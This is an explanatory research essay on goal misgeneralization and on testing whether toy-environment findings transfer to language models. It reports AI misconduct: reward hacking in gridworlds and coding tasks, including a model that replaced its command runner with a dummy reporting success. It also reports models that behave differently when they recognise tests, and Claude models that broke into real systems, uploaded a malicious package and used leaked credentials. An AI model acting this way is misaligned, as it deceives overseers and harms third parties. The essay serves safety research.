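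But reinforcement learning can also produce new behaviours. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a competition mathematics problem that it initially solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the right final answer raised this to 10%, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%, and the model found solutions that combined steps in new ways. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to pretrained models expanded the range of problems they could solve. It attributes the narrowing seen by others largely to supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first. The mixture equations may therefore describe a model best after a supervised stage has given it a few distinct habits, as in the Alice and Bob experiment.

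### More tasks and noisier rewards

The 100,000 CoinRun levels differ in layout but share the same task. A language model trains on many kinds of task, and some will penalize a proxy that works in others. Always choosing option A, for instance, is useless for writing code. This variety should make goal misgeneralization rarer, provided that what the model learns from one task carries over to others.

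Findings from toy environments may not carry over to large models. Barzdukas and colleagues built a mixture of 20 policies, each answering questions under three of six labels. After training on three labels, the model settled on the policy that answered exactly those three, and its accuracy on the others fell to zero. Training on several tasks doesn't help if the model already has a policy that treats those tasks differently from the rest. Training also wouldn't provide any counterexamples to a proxy that works in every training task, such as doing whatever the grader is likely to approve.

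The mazes provide only indirect evidence. Brown and Young found that agents whose training goals covered more features went on to pursue more kinds of object. This suggests that varied training broadens what an agent values, but it doesn't show whether a counterexample in one task removes a proxy in another.

Reward noise should make the failure more common, though perhaps only slightly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes a grader's reliability as

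$$J = \text{share of right answers passed} - \text{share of wrong answers passed}$$

and finds that as long as $J$ is positive, noise mainly slows learning. If the errors are equally common everywhere, they shrink the reward difference between the intended goal and the proxy from $\alpha L$ to $J\alpha L$. With a grader that passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.7, so a 1% share of distinguishing examples has the force of a 0.7% share.

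Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in practice. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, noise rates of up to 20% lowered its average score by no more than one percentage point, though their confidence intervals allow larger losses. They also warn that an overall error rate doesn't describe the learning signal well.

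That warning is especially relevant to goal misgeneralization. If 1% of examples distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and the grader misgrades all of them but no others, its overall error rate is only 1%, yet it rewards the proxy in the cases meant to remove it. The resulting behaviour would be reward hacking under the definitions used here, because the reward was wrong.

### Behaviour in the new situation

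Language models can often tell when researchers are testing them, while a coin agent has no apparent way to know. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that frontier models can distinguish artificial evaluations from real use. They also cite reports of models reasoning about what a grader would reward.

A large language model might pursue the intended goal in anything that looks like a test and a proxy elsewhere, which could hide the misgeneralization. Training examples added to distinguish the goal from the proxy could also be less effective. If they look artificial, the model may learn to behave well only on examples like them. We would need to add a variable to the diagram for whether the model takes the situation to be a test, and the games provide no data on it.

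Language models may also fail in ways that don't look like the pursuit of any goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times in most experiments. They divided the errors into bias (consistent mistakes) and variance (inconsistency between attempts). A proxy goal would appear mainly as bias. In all the frontier models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest ones.

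This suggests that fewer failures on long, difficult tasks will count as goal misgeneralization. But a model whose behavior varies may still have goals. The fine-tuned Gemma model's results varied widely because it alternated between Alice and Bob, even though each character behaved consistently. Hägele and colleagues also didn't train their main models on tasks with a known proxy, so their results provide little evidence about how often a model would learn one.

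### Predictions for each toy finding

The following predictions rely on this evidence about separate mechanisms, some of it from small language models. They use only one attempt to reproduce the toy failures in language models, the multiple-choice experiment in which models learned to choose option A.

| Toy finding | Prediction for large language models | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A correct reward can produce the failure | It can, as the option A experiment already indicates | High |
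| Agents prefer the easier cue | The rule holds, but the easier cue is often a different one | High for the rule, low for any particular ranking of cues |
| Varied training helps | More distinguishing examples usually make the failure rarer | Fairly high |
| Thresholds lie between about 1% and 10% | The numbers don't carry over, and thresholds vary more than in the games | High |
| Agents pursue means as ends | The failure occurs but is weaker when the final goal is familiar and clearly stated | Low |
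| Minimax-regret training helps | It helps where researchers can estimate regret well, but less reliably than in mazes | Moderate |

The prediction about varied training could fail if the grader scores the added examples wrongly, if the model almost never tries the intended behaviour, or if the model can tell the added examples apart from real use. Developers can check the first two before training.

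The required share of examples should vary widely because it depends on how easily the model detects each cue, what habits it already has, how reliable the reward is and how long training lasts. In the GPT-2 experiments, changing only the cue moved that share from 1% to 50%. Familiar goals may need far fewer examples than the cheese did.

The prediction about means and ends is the least certain. The Keys and Chests agent had to learn what keys were for from the reward, while a language model's training text already says that keys open things. Training on long tasks could still teach the model to overvalue steps that were nearly always useful. Developers may also give partial credit for intermediate steps, as Clay and colleagues did. If a model then pursues those steps for their own sake, the cause may be the reward itself, in which case the example wouldn't support the toy finding.

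A large model's prior competence could solve one problem with minimax-regret training, although noisy rewards could create another. The practical estimate of regret failed in Keys and Chests because the agent seldom achieved a high return on the levels that mattered. A pretrained model may succeed occasionally if researchers sample it many times, and its best attempt could show what return is possible. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that base models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when given enough attempts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also argues that more capable systems should be better at finding high-regret situations.

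With a noisy grader, though, the highest-scoring of many attempts may be a wrong answer. If a grader passes each wrong answer with an independent probability of 5%, the chance that it passes at least one of 64 is $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$. An impossible task would then appear solvable and its estimated regret would be high, so the adversary would keep choosing it for training.

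## What happened when such experiments were run on language models

Two experiments on language models closely resemble the coin experiment, because the training reward was correct and pursuing a proxy goal earned just as much reward. People often cite other studies alongside them, some with much larger models, but those studies used incorrect rewards, or documents instead of rewards, so they test different things.

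| Experiment | Models trained | Was the training reward correct? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer always at option A | Ten, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | Yes | Whether the failure occurs, and whether varied examples make it rarer |
| Irrelevant tag on questions that need a web search | A tool-using agent, trained separately for each tag | Yes | Whether the failure occurs, and which cues a model picks up |
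| AI Safety Gridworlds as text | Four, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | No, in the games with the clearest failures | Reward hacking |
| Documents about good and bad AI systems | One, about the size of o4-mini | No reward for the tendency under study | Whether a remedy works beyond the tests closest to it |
| Coding tasks with graders that a model can cheat | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | No | Whether a learned tendency spreads |

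### The right answer in the same place every time

Mishra and colleagues took questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had a language model write three wrong options for each, based on common mistakes. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with the right answer always at option A, then tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled answers. The preference for A grew during training, at very different speeds in different models, so it wasn't simply left over from the original models.

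The final results varied just as much. In Llama 3.1-8B, this training lowered accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised the share of A answers from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and showed little bias toward answering A. Size alone doesn't explain which models fail, since Qwen2.5 models of similar size to the Llama model mostly didn't.

The training algorithm may be part of the explanation. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same question and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

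$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, none of them is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that already solves nearly every problem therefore gets little push towards option A. This may have protected the larger Qwen2.5 models, but it doesn't explain why Llama 3.1-8B failed, since it could solve most of the problems too. All the models also began by answering with a bare letter, when even a capable one would make mistakes.

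Some models still did the mathematics correctly but then chose an option that didn't match their result. On a question about juice box prices, Qwen2.5-3B worked out that the difference was $2, which was option D, but chose A. The next table shows the share of test questions on which a second language model judged the reasoning to be right although the chosen option was wrong. For the last column, Mishra and colleagues took the models trained with the answer at A and trained them for 200 more steps with shuffled answers.

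| Model | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with the answer at A | Then retrained on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9% | 22% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4% | 9% | 8% |

Retraining worked almost completely for Qwen2.5-3B but only partly for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1-8B, even though most of the retraining data consisted of distinguishing examples (about three quarters of the shuffled questions have their right answer somewhere other than A). In the gridworlds, a share of 1% to 10% was enough when the agents saw such examples from the start. These results, like those from Brown and Young's maze agents, suggest that a proxy may be harder to remove once it is established. But the retraining lasted only 200 steps, and a longer run might have removed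 the proxy completely.

The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 50 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 27% of them after shuffled training and on 77% after training with the answer at A. After retraining, it still chose A about 84% of the time in two of its three runs. With only 50 questions, the difference between 77% and 84% may be noise, but retraining didn't remove the habit in those two runs. Someone who checked only the mathematics scores could have missed this.

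The most alarming answers came from a question about careers, in which option A was to earn money by killing people and option B was to earn it through honest work. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A in 4% of 50 attempts, while the version trained with the correct answer at A chose it in 84%. When the researchers swapped the two options, the trained version never chose killing. The training had taught the model to choose a position, and nothing suggests that it had made the model favor violence. Without the swap, the researchers could easily have concluded that correct rewards on school mathematics had corrupted the model's values. Most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

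Distinguishing examples made the failure much rarer in many of these models, at least when such examples made up most of the training questions. The separate evidence on pretraining and cues had suggested this would happen.

### A tag that triggers needless searches

Choosing A takes no skill, so it is a poor match for an agent running and jumping past a coin. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex habit. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which it could usually answer with a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually called for a Python interpreter. In one run, the tag WEB_INDEX_742 appeared before every factual question and no mathematics problem. The agent would therefore earn the same reward whether it learned to search when the question needed it or when the tag appeared.

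At test time, Yang and colleagues put the tag in front of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. On harder problems, the figures were 22.6% and 2.7%. An agent trained without tags hardly reacted to the tag. Two other cues, a "reference" tag and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, had smaller but still substantial effects on GSM8K.

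Whether this is goal misgeneralization is debatable. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search didn't lower the agent's reward unless it led to a wrong answer. With the web-index tag, the agent still got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 84.4% without it. The unwanted behaviour therefore scores almost as well as the intended behaviour under the training reward, which is the measure Langosco and colleagues recommend. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%, but the agent searched in under 10% of those problems, so the searches can't account for the whole drop.

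The agent didn't pick up every cue. When Yang and colleagues attached programming cues to the mathematics problems instead, the agent used Python on factual questions about as often as agents trained without the cues. During training, its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics had barely moved. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. This fits the argument that goal misgeneralization requires robust abilities, but the evidence comes from only two tasks. Searching and programming differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the result.

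Competence made this agent more vulnerable, whereas the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted favouring option A. The difference may be due to when each became competent. The Qwen2.5 models could solve many of the problems before training began, so the intended behaviour was already partly in place. The search agent improved at searching in the same runs in which the tag was always present, so it could learn the skill and the cue together.

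The cue's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put a programming cue on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. A tag that looks like a web source triggered much more searching, presumably because pretraining had already linked such tags to searching. The coin agent started with no such associations, so coin experiments can't show which cues a language model is likely to follow.

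Yang and colleagues also found a way to almost eliminate the needless searches. They had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and for every unnecessary call they subtracted half of the reward for a right answer. This remedy changes the reward, whereas scattering the coins changes only the levels, so its success is not evidence that the coin remedy transfers.

Barzdukas and colleagues provide evidence on larger models, but only for a failure they built in. They repeated the Alice and Bob experiment with models up to Gemma 3 27B, and also replaced the artificial labels with two real sets of questions, one on reading comprehension and one on science. Training on either set still made the model worse on the other. In a version with year labels, training on 2025 questions didn't help with 2026, and further training on 2026 questions didn't help with 2027. Retraining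 such a model on each year's tasks would therefore not prepare it for the next year's.

### Gridworlds with the wrong reward

Language models have also played gridworlds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small games from 2017, into text. In five of the games, the designers deliberately made the reward that the agent receives differ from a hidden score for what they want. Failures in these five games are therefore reward hacking, not goal misgeneralization, and are not a direct test of whether findings on goal misgeneralization transfer.

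In Boat Race, for instance, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. GPT-5-mini did this without any training on the game, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The prompt hadn't mentioned laps, so Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete them. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached without being told.

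A good hidden score could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in a game that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the games. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both measures. In Boat Race, training took the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models to an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden scores ended near zero. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is watching, while the hidden score always counts it as a violation. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score in this game. Its runs on these two games stopped before training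 had fully converged because the budget was limited.

The wrong reward only partly explains the Boat Race result. An agent that completes laps can earn an observed reward of about 50, more than twice what the models got from stepping back and forth, so their strategy was poor even by the flawed reward. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure. The models interpreted the grid well enough to find the nearest reward immediately, but they never tried anything else.

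GRPO can't correct this by itself because it only compares attempts that the model makes, and these models never sampled a full lap. Even if a model completed a lap in one attempt out of a hundred, $0.99^4 \approx 96\%$ of the groups of four used in these experiments would contain no lap to reinforce.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several fixes:

- They gave credit for individual steps instead of whole games, which made no difference.
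- They told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. It explored more at first, then settled on the same shortcut.
- They let it see its last ten steps instead of two, again without success.
- They added a reward for randomness. A small one left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger reduced the model's output to nonsense.

The rewards in these experiments were wrong, but the exploration failure still matters for goal misgeneralization. A competent model may settle on a proxy before it tries the intended behaviour in an example that distinguishes the two. The experiments make this more plausible, but they don't test whether it happens when the reward is correct and a proxy is available.

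Two of the four games had correct rewards. In Island Navigation, most of the models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning also ended the game early, which saved them the small penalty for each step. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal. The others scored badly in training as well, so they had failed to learn the task, which is different from goal misgeneralization. In Distributional Shift, a game about coping with a changed layout, models of every size learned to do well, and their validation scores stayed close to their training scores. That is mildly reassuring, but the game has no second target that always accompanies the first, as the end wall does in CoinRun.

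### Whether tendencies spread

A habit of choosing A or searching too often would be a nuisance, but people worry more about a model that learns something bad in one setting and carries it into many others. Two larger studies examined how far such tendencies spread, though neither used a correct reward that a proxy also satisfied.

In OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI systems, the documents' effect didn't carry over to tests of the models as agents. It was already smaller on questions based on an AI safety textbook than on the questions used to write the documents. The agent tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The later training covered mathematics, code and reasoning but not safety, so safety training can't have hidden the effect. Further reinforcement learning changed the scores on the chat and agent tests more than the documents did.

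On every chat test, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model. If the researchers had compared only the "good" copy with the untreated one, they might have credited the good examples with an improvement that the bad examples also produced. However, they trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

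In the other study, in 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with graders that a model could cheat. The researchers intended the models to learn reward hacking, and both did. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. In one case it replaced the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

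The models also cheated more often in some coding environments they had never seen, occasionally in new ways. In a maze task, however, they rarely searched the computer for the file that calculated their reward, though they exploited it when they found it. The trained models scored essentially zero on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and faked good behaviour, and training made no noticeable difference.

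The researchers also tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by adding warnings that cheating was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and their behaviour on the other tests hardly changed. The researchers suspect the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. They concede that their training may have been too weak and that nearly all the tasks were software engineering.

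Other results suggest the opposite. For a September 2026 assessment of security incidents, Anthropic ran a simulation in which a model could finish its task only by attacking a copy of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight production models tested attacked it, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Earlier experiments also found that learning to hack rewards could make a model misbehave much more broadly.

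Reward hacking spread widely in some large language models and hardly at all in others. The experiments differed in the model, the tasks, the amount of training and whether the researchers had taught the model about the hacks beforehand, so nobody yet knows which difference was responsible. Some attempts to produce broad misalignment in this way reportedly failed and were never published. If so, the published results make broad misalignment look more common than it is, for much the same reason that Opower's first ten sites gave too high an estimate for the later ones. These results don't justify assuming that a language model will show a tendency everywhere because a gridworld agent showed it.

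### Two cases from 2022

Before these experiments, the usual examples of goal misgeneralization in language models were the two in Shah and colleagues' paper. In one, they showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

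Shah and colleagues interpret this as a goal of asking at least one question before answering. Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, and its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. But it had learned the pattern from ten examples in a prompt, with no reward and no change to its parameters. The case shows that a language model can extend correct examples in the wrong way. It has little to do with how reinforcement learning changes a model, so it only weakly supports claims based on the coin agent.

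The other case was InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store, which Shah and colleagues list only as a "possible example". The InstructGPT author they consulted guessed that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions had been quite noisy, because some raters preferred the harmful answer and others didn't. If so, whether the case counts as goal misgeneralization depends on how many wrong rewards we tolerate before we stop calling the reward correct, and there is no agreed number.

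### Why real incidents are hard to classify

This problem is worse for models that companies are now using. An outsider can see what a model did, but whether that behavior is goal misgeneralization depends partly on the rewards the model received in training. Those rewards come from thousands of tasks and graders that companies seldom publish.

Anthropic's assessment shows that even the developer may not be able to tell. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security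 company's database. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Goal misgeneralization, as seen in the coin agent, is one of at least three explanations that fit this behaviour. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, where a reckless step harms nobody. "Complete the task" and "complete the task without harming anyone" could have earned the same reward there and led to different actions only on the real internet.

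| Explanation | What would have happened in training | Evidence from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Correct rewards in simulations, where recklessness did no harm | Anthropic thinks that so many simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation |
| Reward hacking | Rewards for reckless steps in flawed tasks | Some computer-use tasks had no working intended solution, and the model guessed passwords or bypassed logins. This behaviour became rarer during training |
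| Failure to recognise the real internet | Too little experience of real systems | When Anthropic showed the model its evidence one piece at a time, it judged 79% of the pieces to be real |

The evidence is strongest against the explanation that the model simply failed to recognize that the target was real. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from points within it. At one point, when the evidence included signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When one added line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by that route. A reminder of which systems were in scope also stopped it immediately in 90% of reruns, but in only 40% after three more turns.

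One condition for goal misgeneralization is that the model is capable of behaving as intended. Mythos 5 probably met this condition as Shah and colleagues define it, because they count a better prompt as a form of tuning. We still don't know whether the training rewards were correct in the situations that shaped this behaviour.

Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was simulated. This became less common during training, which is some evidence against reward hacking, since we would expect it to become more common if the rewards had encouraged it. However, Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape their test environments more often than others.

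The company that trained the models has also changed its view of the incidents. In July 2026, it described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. If the company can revise its explanation this much within two months, an outsider with one published transcript has little basis for calling the incident goal misgeneralization.

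A training experiment showed more than the transcripts did about how to reduce the problem. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from a checkpoint partway through the original training, using more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned reward on them only by accepting that and stopping. On a scale from 1 (least biased reasoning) to 10 (most biased), the shared checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8.

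These tasks resemble distinguishing examples, because a model that tries to finish by any means loses reward on them. The result is some evidence that the toy finding about varied training holds in a frontier model, at least in direction. But Anthropic measured biased reasoning in simulated tests, not how often a model pursues a known proxy. The extra tasks should also help if earlier training had rewarded recklessness, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

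## Designing and reading a transfer test

In most of these language-model experiments, researchers looked for a failure without first using the game results to predict what they would find. In a transfer test, researchers use a toy-environment finding to predict what will happen in a larger or different model, then train that model to check. They decide exactly what claim to test, write down the prediction, build intermediate settings, and leave the largest model untested until the end. Then they check that the models can pursue the intended goal, measure how often they don't pursue it, and compare the results with the prediction.

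Suppose we want to know whether the coin remedy transfers to language models, that is, whether goal misgeneralization becomes rarer when 2% of a model's training examples distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

### Fixing the claim

This claim is about the direction of an effect, which is one of the five strengths of claim. Researchers also have to state what may change between source and target. The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman divide external validity into four parts, depending on whether the population, the treatment, the outcome or the context changes. One of their examples is a 2015 experiment in Miami, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people. We might ask whether the conversation would work for all adults in Florida (population), with less skilled canvassers (treatment), on attitudes months later (outcome),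 or in New York in 2020 (context).

Adapting the coin remedy to multiple-choice questions changes the treatment, because researchers move the right answer instead of a coin, and the outcome, because they count wrong choices of option A. Pretraining is part of the context because it didn't vary within the source experiments. If half of the game agents had started from pretrained weights, pretraining would be a difference in population, and researchers could have estimated the remedy's effect for those agents and given them more weight. Without such agents, the game data can't show how pretraining changes the effect.

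Egami and Hartman think that statistical adjustment can sometimes account for a new population or context. They know of no general way to correct for the wrong treatment or outcome after an experiment, so researchers should choose the treatment and outcome carefully beforehand.

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) offers another way to make a claim precise. Researchers list the factors that could differ between experiments and mark each as fixed or random. The claim covers only new values of the random factors, within the range the researchers sampled. In the coin experiments, the random seed and the layout of the levels were random, while the game, the network and the training algorithm were fixed. The results therefore support a claim about new coin agents. A claim about language models in general needs an experiment that samples several models and tasks.

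A claim is too vague if two researchers would disagree about which results would refute it. "Distinguishing examples help language models" is too vague. A better version specifies the models and tasks and predicts that the examples will lower the failure rate by at least 10 percentage points on average.

### Writing the prediction down

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of a forecast and its revisions. The OpenAI researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the rate of each kind as their forecast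 for real use.

The team publicly registered its forecasts, scoring rule and hypotheses before the release. The main hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat a naive baseline, in which every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2. A transfer test also needs a baseline, such as the prediction that the remedy will work as well as it did in the next smaller model. If that prediction is as accurate as the one based on the coin game, the coin game has not improved the forecast.

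Williams and colleagues improved their simulation after the release and registered new forecasts the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes. One had weakened a rival forecast based on prompts known to cause trouble, and the other had weakened the naive baseline because someone had entered 74 incidents per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

| Comparison | *p*-value, first forecasts | *p*-value, revised forecasts | *p*-value, after corrections |
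|---|---|---|---|
| Against the naive baseline | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Against the rival forecast | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The corrected forecasts did not beat the naive baseline overall. Williams and colleagues also say the 0.047 is not confirmatory, because they corrected the forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Without the registrations, readers could not tell how much the result depended on the version of the forecasts.

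### Changing one difference at a time

If a remedy works for a coin agent but fails for a large language model, the two systems differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell which difference is responsible. Testing the remedy in intermediate settings can narrow down the cause. A cheese maze described in text is a convenient starting point because researchers can use it to train both a small network from scratch and a pretrained language model. In each of the following comparisons, they would train some models with the remedy and some without it.

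| Difference | Settings to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Small and large models from one family | Pretraining data, reward, share of distinguishing levels |
| Pretraining | Random starting weights and pretrained weights | Architecture, levels, reward |
| Stated goal | Prompts with and without an instruction to reach the cheese | Levels, reward |
| Task breadth | Mazes alone and mazes mixed with other tasks | Number of ordinary and distinguishing maze levels |

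EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* recommends this kind of design, in which researchers assign the suspected cause themselves. Otherwise, an unmeasured difference between the settings may explain the result. Changing each of the four differences separately requires five settings, including the starting point. Running each setting ten times with the remedy and ten times without it takes 100 runs. Testing every combination requires 16 settings and 320 runs.

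A design that tests fewer combinations can miss interactions between factors. For example, a written instruction may have no effect on a network with no language training but greatly help a pretrained one. Researchers who can't run all 16 combinations should at least test every combination of pretraining and stated goal.

Comparing models that companies have already released would cost even less, but it can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training data. König and colleagues point out that newer model families differ from older ones in both, and that developers increasingly choose data that resembles benchmark tasks.

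Sometimes an earlier study provides a useful comparison. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the answer options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. This lowered accuracy by up to 36% without any training. The models may therefore prefer A partly because they already tended to copy patterns before reinforcement learning.

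Some evidence supports choosing settings at random. *AExGym* (2024), a collection of test problems for experimental design, includes one in which researchers measure an effect at a few sites and predict its sign at the others. Choosing the sites uniformly at random led to better predictions than a standard optimal design. This result comes from only one dataset, but it is a reason not to rely entirely on intuition when picking tasks.

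*Sign Congruence, External Validity and Replication* warns that repeating a study does not, in general, teach us about external validity. Comparing the size or sign of two studies' results can do so only if the studies have essentially the same design. If researchers count failures differently in the maze and in the next setting, the effect may appear to change because of the difference in counting.

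The remedy should also work in the text maze before anyone changes anything else. If it doesn't, converting the game to text has already changed something important, and there is no effect for later comparisons to track.

### Keeping the largest model out

Researchers building a transfer test make many small decisions about prompts, learning rates and what counts as a failure. If they can see the largest model's results as they decide, they may adjust the test until the prediction succeeds. They should make these decisions using the smaller models and run the largest one last. If they run it, change the procedure and run it again, the second run no longer tests the original prediction.

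Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, held out one model at a time. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about other subjects. The two rates approximately followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\rm other}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\rm trained}),$$

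where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. Here, $\alpha$ is the line's intercept, not the share of distinguishing examples. When they fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery, where 1 would be perfect.

OLMo-3-7B was an exception. After training on extreme sports, it had a slope $\beta$ of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. If both rates start at 50% and the rate in the trained subject rises to 84%, the rate in the other subject would rise to about 69% with a slope of 0.5, but only to about 56% with a slope of 0.16.

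The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained, so a line that holds across models may not hold for a new training method. These models learned from bad answers, so the results are about how far a trained tendency spreads, not about goal misgeneralization.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) held out the five strongest of 17 models. Before training, forecasters estimated the probability that fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a failure such as deception more common. The paper scored them by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

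Frontier language models that only read the question and some of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The best method scored 0.80 and combined an AI's detailed reading of the dataset with how common the failure usually was and how often the target model already showed it.

That method also beat a forecaster that had results from weaker models trained on the same data. Results from smaller models may therefore be a poorer guide to a larger one than we would hope. But the forecaster was a language model reading a table of results, and a statistical method might have made better predictions from the same table.

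### Predicting the sign

Before running the largest model, researchers can use the intermediate results to predict whether the remedy will help at all. Egami and Hartman call this sign generalization, and it needs weaker assumptions than predicting the size of the effect. Their test starts with a one-sided *p*-value for each of $K$ settings. This is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the remedy had no benefit there. They sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and calculate

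$$\tilde p_{(r)}=\max\{\tilde p_{(r-1)},\ (K-r+1)\,p_{(r)}\}, \qquad \tilde p_{(0)}=0.$$

A small $\tilde p_{(r)}$ is evidence that the remedy helps in at least $r$ of the settings. Here is an invented example with five settings:

| Remedy helps in | Sorted *p*-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 setting | 0.0008 | 5 | 0.004 |
| At least 2 settings | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
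| At least 3 settings | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 |
| At least 4 settings | 0.020 | 2 | 0.040 |
| All 5 settings | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, there is evidence that the remedy helps in at least four of the five settings. Egami and Hartman applied the test to four survey experiments in the United States and Denmark on how voters credit or blame the government for economic news. Supporters of opposition parties showed the predicted bias in 11 of 12 comparisons, and supporters of governing parties in 8 of 12. Most of the exceptions came from Denmark, where politics is less polarized. Knowing whether the exceptions were all pretrained models would be just as useful in a transfer test.

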